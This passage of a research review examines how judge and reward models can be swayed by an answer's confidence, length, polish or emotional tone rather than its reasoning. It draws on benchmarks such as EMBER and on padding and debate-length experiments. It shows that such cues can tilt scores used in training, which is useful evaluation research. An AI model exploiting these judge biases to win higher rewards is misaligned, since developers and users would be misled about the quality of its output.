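# Confidence, fluency, length and emotional tone as cues in language models' ratings of argument strength

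## Argument strength, surface cues and how bias is measured

A judge model is a language model that receives one or more texts with an instruction to evaluate them, for instance by rating helpfulness from 1 to 10, and returns a score, a label or a choice. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, count graders, verifiers and reward models among the roles of such models. The practice spread through chatbot benchmarks. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 compare chatbots' replies to open-ended questions with no answer key, and found that it agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Judge models are also cheap to use. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, paid between $0.31 and $7.28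 per thousand verdicts from five judge models of 2026.

Developers use the same kind of rating to train other models. A reward model, typically a language model, gives each response a single score, and the model in training learns to produce higher-scoring responses more often. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that a flaw in the judge then both raises worse systems on a leaderboard and misleads the model that learns from its ratings. Researchers have also begun to use judge models on arguments, to rank debate contributions or to decide between opposing legal submissions.

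A judge model may rate an argument higher because it sounds more confident, is longer, reads more smoothly or is more emotional, without any change in its reasons. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the rating is supposed to measure.

### Three things a rating can measure

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and sorted them under three dimensions.

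*Cogency* is an argument's logical quality. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, bear on the conclusion and together give enough reason to draw it.

*Effectiveness* is rhetorical quality, or success in persuading the intended audience. Its components are the author's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style and good arrangement.

*Reasonableness* is how much an argument helps settle a disagreement in a way the audience can accept. It includes answering the objections the author could have anticipated.

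Wachsmuth and colleagues left "strength" out of their taxonomy because its definition is unclear. They trace the problem to an old question about whether strength means actually persuading an audience or deserving to. One earlier project on student essays had defined it as the number of readers an essay would persuade. For studying bias, the useful sense is the narrower, logical one, in which argument strength is how well the reasons given support the conclusion. Convincingness, by contrast, is how persuasive a rater finds an argument, whatever its logical merit.

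If two texts give the same reasons for the same conclusion, one in flat prose and one in anger, their premises are equally relevant and sufficient, so any gap between their scores for argument strength is an error. A gap in effectiveness scores may be correct, because emotional appeal is part of effectiveness. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), which applied the same taxonomy to 5,285 arguments, describes effectiveness as the persuasive power of how an argument is stated. A judge can still get effectiveness wrong by rating the angry version higher when real audiences find it no more persuasive. Reasonableness falls somewhere in between, since the audience has to accept how an argument is expressed as well as what it says, and a sneer can fairly lower the score.

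Wachsmuth and colleagues treat clarity as a precondition of logical quality because vague wording can hide a fallacy. A more fluent rewrite may therefore deserve a higher cogency score if it removes an ambiguity, but not if it only improves the rhythm.

Human raters do not separate the dimensions very well. Three experts scored 304 short texts from a debate website on every dimension, and their scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81 (1 would be a perfect match). Good reasons may make a text more persuasive, or a general impression of the text may have influenced both scores; the correlation does not show which. Emotional appeal correlated only weakly with cogency (0.27) and effectiveness (0.31), but 235 of the 304 texts received the middle score for it, so there was little emotion to affect the other scores.

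Judge models can at least be told to assess a single dimension. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) used 1,271 debate arguments to ask 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) which of two arguments was better on the logical, rhetorical or dialectical dimension. The best model reached a kappa of 0.493 against human choices, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. That is moderate, but hard to interpret, because only one crowdworker judged each pair and we don't know how often a second would have agreed. Crowdworkers may not agree very often on persuasiveness. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), those who compared debaters agreed at only 0.188 on a similar scale.

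A judge's disagreement with a human label is therefore weak evidence of bias. A cleaner test compares the judge's ratings of two versions of a text that differ only in wording.

### The four cues

A surface cue is a feature of wording or presentation that can change while an argument's claims and reasons stay the same. This report covers four: confidence, fluency, length and emotional tone.

Confidence is how sure a text sounds. Boosters such as "I am confident that" raise it, and hedges such as "I think" or "I'm not sure" lower it. Some papers call boosters "strengtheners" and hedges "weakeners". Length is the number of words, and padding means words that add no content. Fluency is how smoothly the text reads, including its grammar, its rhythm and the links between sentences. Emotional tone is the feeling the wording conveys, such as cheerfulness, fear or anger.

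An invented argument shows what a rewrite for each cue might look like.

| Version | Text | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The council should lower the speed limit on Mill Road from 50 to 30 km/h. Eleven crashes happened there last year, and a car at 30 needs about half the distance to stop. | (starting point, 33 words) |
| Boosted | The council should definitely lower the speed limit on Mill Road from 50 to 30 km/h. Eleven crashes happened there last year, and there is no doubt that a car at 30 needs about half the distance to stop. | The conclusion, both reasons and their order |
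| Hedged | I think the council should lower the speed limit on Mill Road from 50 to 30 km/h, though I'm not sure. Eleven crashes happened there last year, and a car at 30 needs, I believe, about half the distance to stop. | The proposal, both reasons and their order; the writer's commitment drops |
| Padded | The council should lower the speed limit on Mill Road from 50 to 30 km/h. In other words, the limit on that road, now 50, should come down to 30. Eleven crashes happened there last year, which means that last year the road had eleven crashes. A car at 30 also needs about half the distance to stop; it comes to a halt, that is, in roughly half the space. | Every claim; each one now appears twice |
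| Polished | The council should cut Mill Road's speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h: the road saw eleven crashes last year, and at 30 a car stops in about half the distance. | The conclusion, both reasons and, nearly, the length |
| Emotional | I am sick with worry about Mill Road. The council should, please, lower the speed limit there from 50 to 30 km/h. Eleven awful crashes happened there last year, and a car at 30 needs, thank heaven, only about half the distance to stop. | The conclusion, both reasons and their order |

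None of these versions is a perfectly clean test, and the hedged one is the most problematic. "I'm not sure" can be read as describing the writer's state of mind without changing the proposal. It can also be read as weakening the conclusion. A weaker conclusion needs less support, so the same two reasons support it better, and a careful judge could fairly give the argument a higher score. The hedge on the stopping distance has the opposite effect, because a premise offered less firmly gives less support. Short factual answers mostly avoid the problem. "I'm not sure, but the capital of Australia is Canberra" is exactly as correct as the same answer without the hedge. Much of the research on hedges uses answers of that kind, so its results carry over to arguments only with the reservation that a hedge can change how strong an argument actually is.

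The other rewrites also change more than the cue they are meant to vary. The colon in the polished version makes it clearer that the crashes are a reason for the proposal. "Awful" suggests that the crashes were serious, which isn't stated in the plain version. The padded version was deliberately written to repeat itself, but a model told to lengthen an argument may well add an example or another reason, and giving a higher rating for a new reason isn't bias.

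*RATE* (2024), a study of how reward models respond to single features of a text, includes a film review rewritten with the aim of changing only its sentiment. The rewrite turned "a well crafted film" into a poorly crafted one and a recommendation into a warning, which for a review is a change of content. *RATE* partly addresses this problem by rewriting the new version back to the original sentiment and comparing the two rewrites, so that both texts contain the changes the rewriting model tends to introduce.

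Cues also occur together. The emotional version above is a third longer than the plain one, so a judge that rates longer texts higher would seem to be responding to emotion. To limit this, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), a benchmark built from chatbot replies, controls for length when it selects texts for the other cues. Clarity is harder to hold constant, and Lukassen and colleagues concede that an emotional rewrite may affect it.

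### One text at a time, or two

In a pointwise rating, the judge is given one text and returns a score or a correct/incorrect verdict. In a pairwise comparison, it is given two texts and picks the better one or, if allowed, declares a tie.

Zheng and colleagues set out the trade-off. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, so that 10 texts make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Pointwise scores avoid this cost, but they can miss small differences and may drift when someone replaces the judge model. To get from pairwise verdicts to a ranking, Ocampo and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method that gives each argument *i* a latent strength γ and sets

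P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

An argument with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four.

How much a cue affects a judge depends on whether the judge compares two texts directly or scores each one separately. Tripathi and colleagues ran two tests of this, neither of which used arguments. In the first, they took pairs of chatbot replies and rewrote the one the judge had rejected to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference then flipped in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored each reply separately on a 1–7 scale. In the second, both replies followed the same formatting instructions perfectly. Four open-weight judges gave them equal scores 85 to 93% of the time, yet declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of direct comparisons. When two texts meet the instruction's criterion equally well, they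 differ mainly in the cue, so a judge reluctant to call a tie has little else to base its choice on. Separate scores may seem more robust partly because a seven-point scale can miss small shifts.

### Counting the effect

Three measures recur in this research.

*Change in accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are right with the cue minus the share that are right without it. Suppose a judge marks 90 of 100 answers correctly. After someone adds hedges to the answers, 8 of its right verdicts turn wrong and 2 of its wrong verdicts turn right, so accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, a change of −6 points. The measure requires a correct answer to check verdicts against, so it works for factual questions but not for most arguments.

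*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced the *verdict switch rate*, the share of verdicts that change in either direction. In the example, it is 8% + 2% = 10%. If 5 verdicts had changed in each direction, the switch rate would still be 10%, but accuracy would have stayed the same.

The *signed bias score*, as used in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the cue minus the share in which it prefers the version without it. It suits pairs of equal quality, where the right verdict is a tie. Suppose that in 50 such pairs, a judge prefers the longer text in 30, prefers the shorter in 8 and declares a tie in 12. The score is (30 − 8) / 50 = +0.44, on a scale from −1 (always the shorter text) to +1 (always the longer). Ties stay in the denominator; without them, the score would be 22 / 38 = +0.58. With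 only 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around +0.44 runs from roughly +0.23 to +0.65.

Switch rates have a weakness too, because judge models change some verdicts even when the input stays the same. When Lukassen and colleagues sent the same pair of chatbot replies twice, the five judges of 2026 reversed their verdicts on 2 to 9% of pairs. To correct for this, the researchers subtract the share of verdicts that change on a plain repeat from the share that change with the cue. For a judge with a 10% switch rate and a 4% repeat rate, only the excess of 6 percentage points is evidence of bias.

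A count of verdicts can also miss changes in the probabilities behind them. The same study tested models that return a probability for each option instead of a written verdict. In four of its tests, on 19 to 24% of prompts, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 but its verdict stayed the same. These shifts would matter in training, where the probability itself serves as the reward.

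The effect of a cue on a judge's accuracy depends on which text carries it. A judge that rewards padding makes errors only when the worse text is padded, while one that penalizes padding makes errors only when the better text is padded. An experiment that always pads the worse text will make a judge that penalizes padding look robust, or even unusually accurate. Lukassen and colleagues therefore added several of their cues to each text in turn.

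### Presentation order

In pairwise comparison, many judges also favour a text because of its position in the prompt. For example, a judge unaffected by length might pick the first text in 60 of 100 evenly matched pairs and the second in 40. If the longer text always came first, the judge's signed bias score for length would be +0.20, entirely because of position.

To correct for the effect of order, researchers can ask the model to compare the two texts twice, reversing their order the second time. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same text wins both times, and otherwise record a tie. Other researchers average the two results or assign the order at random.

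Some judges need this treatment more than others. In 2023, on pairs of very similar chatbot replies, GPT-4 gave the same answer in both orders only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24%. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping changed 37 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, but at most 6 for the five judges of 2026. Order effects therefore seem to be shrinking, but other results from 2026 still show them in some judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on order in 908 pairs. It favoured the second text in 794 of them and the first in one, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no preference for either position. On legal arguments, the closest of these materials to arguments in general, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a significant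 preference for one position in eight judge models.

Verdicts seem to flip on pairs that the judge cannot decide on the merits. For the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the verdict in the original order matched the reference label on 60 to 69% of stable pairs but on only 47 to 51% of flipping pairs, which is about chance.

### Why the figures do not share a scale

The published numbers mostly can't be compared to establish, say, that length sways judges more than confidence does. A signed score of +0.44, a switch rate of 10% and a loss of 6 accuracy points measure different things, and no formula converts one into another. A judge that prefers the longer text in half the pairs and the shorter text in the other half has a signed score of zero, however much length influences each verdict.

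Even figures with similar names can count different things. Tripathi and colleagues count only flips towards a reply that the judge had first rejected, the verdict switch rate includes changes in both directions, and Lukassen and colleagues subtract the changes that happen by chance. Flip rates also depend on how the verdict is read. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 pairs on which the judge did not open its reply with a verdict. Swapping the order flipped 89.7% of the verdicts when they were forced from the model's probabilities for its first word, but 47.5% when they were taken from its written reply.

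The size of each change also affects the comparison. The boosted version of the Mill Road argument adds six words, while the padded version more than doubles the length. If padding changed a judge's ratings more, that could reflect a stronger bias toward length or a bigger change to the text. Ranking the cues requires at least the same judge, texts and measure, and even then the ranking holds only for rewrites of about the same strength as those tested.

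## Experiments that change how confident an answer sounds

A single phrase can change how confident a text sounds. Two experiments varied confidence this way in short factual answers, using judge models from 2024. A third, published in October 2026, used whole research papers and newer judges.

### EMBER: one added phrase

Dongryeol Lee and colleagues built a benchmark called EMBER for *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* Half of it consists of 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot gave to trivia and search questions. People had already marked these answers as correct or incorrect. Each answer has a plain version, and GPT-4o made two more by adding a phrase that expresses confidence (a booster) or doubt (a hedge). The phrases came from the 20 boosters and 20 hedges that language models use most, in proportion to how often models use them. The most common boosters were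 "I am confident" and "I am certain", and the most common hedges were "I'm not sure" and "I cannot say for certain". The researchers checked the new versions by hand and corrected about 2% of them.

Each judge received the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer to be graded, and had to mark that version correct or incorrect. This required no knowledge of trivia, only checking whether the two answers matched. The table gives the share of GPT-4's 844 correct answers that each judge accepted.

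| Judge model | Plain | Boosted | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

The GPT-4-turbo row differs from the published one, which probably has its columns swapped. In their main results, Lee and colleagues report that this model accepts slightly more answers when they are hedged (88.5% against 86.5%), and describe it as an exception. But their separate results for the two sets of questions combine to 91.7% for plain answers and 88.5% for hedged ones, which are the figures printed in the columns for incorrect answers. GPT-4-turbo therefore probably behaved like the other judges.

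All five judges accepted plain statements most often, boosted ones next and hedged ones least. Statements with an explicit claim of confidence were accepted 0.3 to 4.9 points less often than plain statements, so the judges did not simply reward confidence. Awkward wording may be part of the reason. In one boosted reply elsewhere in EMBER, for example, 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds.

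Results for answers from Bing's chatbot were similar, but the drops were smaller. Hedges lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of the chatbot's correct answers from 88.9% to 82.3%, and Llama-3-8B's from 92.4% to 66.6%. Boosters again did not raise acceptance for any judge.

Hedges made the judges look better on incorrect answers. Llama-3-8B rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's incorrect answers when they were plain and 87.2% when they were hedged. But it was rejecting more answers of every kind, not getting better at finding errors, and its overall accuracy fell because most of the answers were correct.

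Some of EMBER's hedges change the answer as well as lowering its confidence. "Seems unlikely" (6.7% of the hedges) can reverse an answer's meaning. "I don't know" (4.4%) withdraws the answer, and "I cannot provide a definitive answer" (10.3%) comes close to doing so. A judge has some reason to reject an answer that begins with "I don't know". These three phrases make up about a fifth of the hedges, so in principle they could explain all of GPT-4o's 19-point drop, though not Llama-3-8B's. They probably explain only part of it, because Llama-3-70B and GPT-4-turbo were given the same phrases and dropped by about 3 points.

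### Choosing between a right and a wrong reply

The other half of EMBER contains 823 simple instructions, such as converting seconds to milliseconds or picking the colours of the rainbow from a list. For each instruction, GPT-4o wrote a correct reply and a plausible but incorrect one. Each reply has a plain, a boosted and a hedged version, which makes nine pairings of a correct reply with an incorrect one. Here the judges had no reference answer and could not declare a tie. They compared each pair in both orders, and Lee and colleagues averaged the results. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct reply in four of the pairings.

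| Judge model | Both plain | Correct boosted, incorrect plain | Correct hedged, incorrect boosted | Correct hedged, incorrect plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 67.4% | 52.2% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 83.3% | 75.8% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 70.4% | 63.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 89.8% | 88.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.9% | 90.3% | 88.3% |

When only the correct reply was hedged, Llama-3-8B picked the incorrect one more than half the time. The last two columns show that all five judges picked an incorrect reply over a hedged correct one more often when the incorrect reply was stated plainly than when it came with a claim of certainty.

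Hedging both replies had little effect on accuracy. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 78.9%, although 22.1% of its verdicts switched, in nearly equal numbers each way.

Lee and colleagues then tested a setup closer to how developers use judges, in which Llama-3-70B compared replies from GPT-4o with replies from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its replies. This 36-point drop is more than twice the same judge's drop when one reply was right and the other wrong (88.5% to 72.0%). In the model comparison, both replies could be right or both wrong, so the judge often couldn't choose between them on correctness. A model that hedged only when it was uncertain would presumably lose less, but a leaderboard run this way would still penalize it for those hedges.

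Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. In the right-against-wrong pairs, a warning that such phrases "may be deceiving" reduced the loss that hedges caused Llama-3-70B from 16.5 points to 14.2, and asking it to reason before its verdict reduced the loss to 7.7. In the question-answering test, both changes made the effect of hedges larger. Hedges lowered the model's acceptance of GPT-4's correct answers by 3.0 points under the original prompt, 4.3 with the warning and 13.6 with reasoning.

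### The human check

For comparison, Lee and colleagues gave 100 of the question-answering items to nine annotators in three groups of three, with each group seeing only one version of the answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and boosted answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. On the same measure, which counts correct and incorrect answers together, GPT-4o scored about 90% on plain answers and 80% on hedged ones across all 2,000 items.

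The check covered 100 items, too few to rule out that people mark hedged answers down by a few points, but a penalty as large as GPT-4o's looks unlikely. The result also makes it harder to defend judges that reject "I don't know, but…", because the annotators' versions used hedges from the same list. The annotators agreed with each other somewhat less on hedged answers (a kappa of 0.68, against 0.79 on plain ones), so the hedges may have made some items harder to decide.

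The annotators had the reference answer and were instructed to check whether the answer they were judging matched it. Someone rating an argument usually has no such reference. Hosking and colleagues found that assertive wording did affect human annotators who had to find the errors themselves.

### PolyJudge-Uncertain: an effect that disappeared

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested whether judges also penalize hedges in languages other than English. Their benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, has 320 factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. They wrote every answer in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), once as a direct statement and once with a hedge such as "I think" or "probably", for a total of 5,120 items. They call the direct statements "assertive", but these contain no boosters and correspond to EMBER's plain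 answers. The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and it always had a reference answer.

Before building the full set, Datta and Baitalik ran a pilot with 80 items based on five questions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 19 of the 20 correct assertive answers (95%) but only 12 of the 20 correct hedged ones (60%). The gap looks like a strong bias, but the samples are small. When they read the errors, they found that some of the hedged wording, especially in Hindi, was unnatural or ambiguous enough for the judge to misunderstand.

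They replaced the templates with simpler ones and added automatic checks for problems such as duplicates, mislabelled items and text in the wrong script. On the full set, GPT-4o-mini accepted 99.84% of correct assertive answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones, a difference of one answer out of 1,280. The judge made ten pointwise errors in all 5,120 items, and seven came from a question for which the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon.

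A faulty template can produce an effect like the pilot's because the fault recurs in every item. Suppose a Hindi hedge meant to say "it is probably X" can also be read as "it is doubtful that it's X". Each hedged answer may then make a different claim from its plain partner, and a judge that rejects the hedged answers will seem biased against hedges. The plain template doesn't have this fault, so the extra errors affect only the hedged answers, and adding more questions doesn't remove them. Someone who knows the language can catch the problem by reading the rewrites and checking that they still say the same thing.

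The repaired benchmark doesn't prove that judges ignore hedges when they rate one answer at a time. It contains 64 times as many questions as the pilot, so the templates weren't the only change. The task is also so easy for GPT-4o-mini that a slight reluctance to accept hedged answers might never change a yes/no verdict. "I think" is a much milder hedge than "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which may be one reason EMBER found a penalty and PolyJudge-Uncertain did not. Another may be the choice of judge, since two of EMBER's five judges lost only about 3 points on GPT-4's answers.

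### Breaking ties and overriding correctness

GPT-4o-mini still favored assertive answers after the repair when it compared two answers directly. Datta and Baitalik ran three comparisons of 1,280 pairs each, randomizing the order.

| Pair | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

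When both answers were correct, the judge almost always preferred the assertive one, even though it could have declared a tie. The signed bias score was +0.997, nearly the maximum. But the judge preferred a wrong assertive answer to a correct hedged one only twice.

GPT-4o-mini declared a tie for 89% of the pairs in which both answers were wrong, so it was not reluctant to declare ties in general. Datta and Baitalik suspect that the format of the answers matters. A direct statement looks more like the short reference answer than "I think it's X" does, and a judge asked which of two correct answers is "more correct" may choose the closer match. When neither answer agrees with the reference, this resemblance matters less. They therefore describe the result as a preference specific to this kind of task and don't claim a general bias against hedging.

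It is also debatable whether the 1,276 verdicts are mistakes. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, allows an unbiased model to score a plain correct answer above a hedged correct one, as long as both score at least as high as any wrong answer. A wrong answer should score at least as high when hedged as when stated plainly. By that standard, preferring "Canberra" to "probably Canberra" is acceptable, and the errors are the 116 wins for wrong assertive answers over wrong hedged ones. The reward models in the study did worse than GPT-4o-mini on this test. All significantly preferred direct wrong answers, and their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged.

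Hedges led to wrong verdicts more often in EMBER. When only the correct reply was hedged, 30.5% of Llama-3-8B's verdicts and 5.3% of GPT-4o's changed from right to wrong. These judges had to determine which reply was correct without a reference answer, whereas GPT-4o-mini had one. This suggests that how confident a reply sounds has more influence when the judge is less sure about the content. The evidence is indirect, because the two experiments also used different judges, hedges and questions.

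If judge models use confidence only to break ties, experiments on short factual answers probably understate the problem for arguments. No reference answer settles which of two arguments is stronger, and the difference is often small. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of arguments and finds 40 of them about equally strong. Confidence would then decide up to 40 verdicts, and training on those verdicts would reward the more confident wording every time.

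### Longer texts and newer judges

No published experiment appears to have changed only the hedges and boosters in short everyday arguments, like the one about Mill Road, and asked recent judge models to rate the arguments' strength. Two studies have done part of this.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models assess job interview answers in confident and hedged versions with identical technical content. Llama 70B rated 7 of 11 confident answers as showing at least a basic understanding, and none of the hedged ones as showing a clear understanding. OLMoE, a smaller open-weight model, credited two hedged answers with a "strong grasp" of the subject and five confident ones with "deep knowledge". These numbers are very small, and the models were also assessing the candidate. Because a candidate's confidence is some evidence of what they know, a lower rating for a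 hedged answer is less clearly a mistake than it would be if the models only had to decide whether the answer was correct.

The larger study used texts much closer to arguments, because research papers give reasons for their conclusions at length. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a high-confidence and a low-confidence version, with instructions to leave every claim, number and citation unchanged. Six judge models then reviewed one version at a time and rated it overall from 1 to 10. The average ratings were as follows.

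| Judge model | Original | High-confidence | Low-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six judges rated the low-confidence version significantly below the original. Two judges (GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3) rated the high-confidence version significantly above the original, and two others (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) rated it significantly below. These results fit a penalty for hedging, as in EMBER, better than the abstract's conclusion that LLM reviewers "systematically reward confident rhetoric".

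Most of these differences are small, but they can change the decision on a paper near the acceptance cutoff. With the cutoff at 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their high-confidence version and 2.8% only in their low-confidence version. Shortening the review prompt made little difference. GPT-5.5's decisions changed less often, with corresponding figures of 5.6% and 1.0%.

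To separate the effects of hedges and boosters, Macharla Vasu and colleagues edited the rewritten papers with word lists and simple rules, then had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash judge the results. Adding hedges to the high-confidence papers lowered all three judges' ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the version without the extra hedges in 39% of cases and the version with them in 6%. Removing boosters from the high-confidence papers had a significant effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rated the edited papers lower. Adding boosters to the low-confidence papers lowered all three judges' ratings. The last drop may be due more to the editing than to the boosters, since a rule that inserts "clearly" into a sentence full of "may" and "appears" can easily produce a contradiction.

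The judges also scored each paper on soundness, significance, clarity and evidence. The evidence score, which measures whether the experiments convincingly support the claims, is close to argument strength. All six judges gave the high-confidence version better scores for soundness, significance and evidence. If hedges only made the conclusions more modest, and so easier to support, the low-confidence version should have scored better on evidence.

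But the hedges also affected the premises. Macharla Vasu and colleagues illustrate their method on their own introduction, which describes changing a paper's style "while preserving" its content. The low-confidence version says "while seeking to preserve", which leaves open whether the attempt succeeded. A careful reviewer could fairly lower the score for that. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that a qualification can correct an overclaim but can also introduce a doubt that the source doesn't raise. On an automatic check of factual consistency, where 1 is a perfect match, the low-confidence papers scored 0.895 and the high-confidence ones 0.965. Some of the gap comes from the hedging words themselves, but with hedges and boosters removed, the low-confidence papers still scored only 0.935.

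The rewriting also added many more hedges than boosters. The low-confidence versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, nine times as many as the originals, while the high-confidence versions contained 3.2 boosters, up from 1.9. This may partly explain why hedges seemed to have a larger effect. EMBER makes a fairer comparison because it uses one phrase per answer, either a hedge or a booster, and models still penalized hedges more. The comparison with the originals is also flawed because Claude Opus 5 was instructed to delete every mention of an appendix, which may have made both rewrites look less thorough.

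One of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed more closely with the human reviewers' scores for the original papers than the reviewers agreed with each other. But the reviewers read only the originals, so it is unknown whether they would also have penalized the hedging in the low-confidence versions, as the model did.

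## Experiments that change length and polish

Extra words and language mistakes, like hedges, can change a text's content as well as its wording. The result of a length experiment depends on the content of the added words, and in experiments on polish, bad grammar can obscure an answer's meaning.

### Repeated lists and longer debates

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 chatbot answers that each contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased list in front of the original, so that a list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. Language models acting as judges compared the padded and original answers, and failed if they preferred the longer one. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers, and GPT-4 failed on 8.7%.

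With so few answers, these rates amount to 21 failures for each of the other judges and 2 for GPT-4. That gap is too large to be chance, but GPT-4's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. The judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so the failures did not come from an inability to call one. A list that makes every point twice is fairly easy to spot, even when the wording differs, so GPT-4's low rate does not show how it would treat padding that reads like an explanation.

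In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) encountered the length problem with actual arguments while studying whether debate helps a poorly informed judge learn the truth from better-informed models. Two language models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. A judge who had not read the story followed three rounds of argument and picked an answer. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

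In early trials, debaters that revised their arguments after criticism won more often. They also wrote much longer arguments, so Khan and colleagues could not tell whether quality or length explained the wins. They therefore held a separate tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words, for six debaters in all. GPT-4-Turbo judged the matches, which used 291 questions. Each debater argued for both answers, so none gained from being assigned the easier side.

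Khan and colleagues summarized the results as Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The difference between two players' ratings, E₁ and E₂, predicts how often the first will beat the second:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Two players with equal Elo ratings are each expected to win half the time. A player rated 100 points higher is expected to win 64% of the time, and one rated 200 points higher 76%. Only the differences matter, so the researchers could set one debater's rating to zero and measure the others from it. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model in another notation, where a player with rating E has strength γ = 10^(E/400). Unlike a simple win rate, an Elo rating accounts for the strength of the opponents, which was useful because the tournament matched debaters with similar records and did not play every possible pairing.

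The ratings rose markedly with the word limit. Khan and colleagues call this a verbosity bias and describe GPT-4-Turbo as preferring longer arguments to shorter, more truthful ones. The tournament alone does not establish this, because some of the extra length may well have been extra evidence. A debater with 300 words per round can make more points and quote more of the story than one with 100, and verified quotations are the only hard evidence for a judge who has not read the story. In another of their tests, GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately when it was given quotations alone than when it was also given the debaters' own prose, and least accurately when it was given prose without quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the bias is difficult to separate from the quality of the arguments.

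To remove this variation in length, they asked debaters in the main experiments for about 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. Stating a target in the prompt was not enough, because Claude 2.1 sometimes exceeded it by 70 words.

They also tested whether length affected how often human judges found the right answer. The judges gave 578 verdicts on debates about 32 questions, with arguments of 80 to 110 words in one condition and 300 to 350 in the other. Across their experiments with GPT-4 debaters, human accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%. Both sides of a debate had the same length limit, however, so the test could not show whether people favour the longer of two arguments. Sixteen of the judges had earlier filled in a questionnaire, in which 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge and 38% saw no difference.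 Most (81%) relied mainly on the quotations, which again suggests that longer arguments can help for good reasons.

### Padding against completeness

Soumik built two sets of answer pairs to separate the effect of length from that of content. The questions covered maths, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions, so few of the answers would have been arguments.

The first set has 50 pairs. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer (64 words on average) and an expanded version (178 words on average, or 2.8 times the length) that was supposed to elaborate without adding new facts. Since the extra text was meant to be filler, the right verdict was a tie. The second set has 25 pairs, each with a thorough answer (485 words on average) and the same answer cut off at the end of a sentence after roughly 40% of its length. Here the judge should have preferred the longer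 answer because it was more complete.

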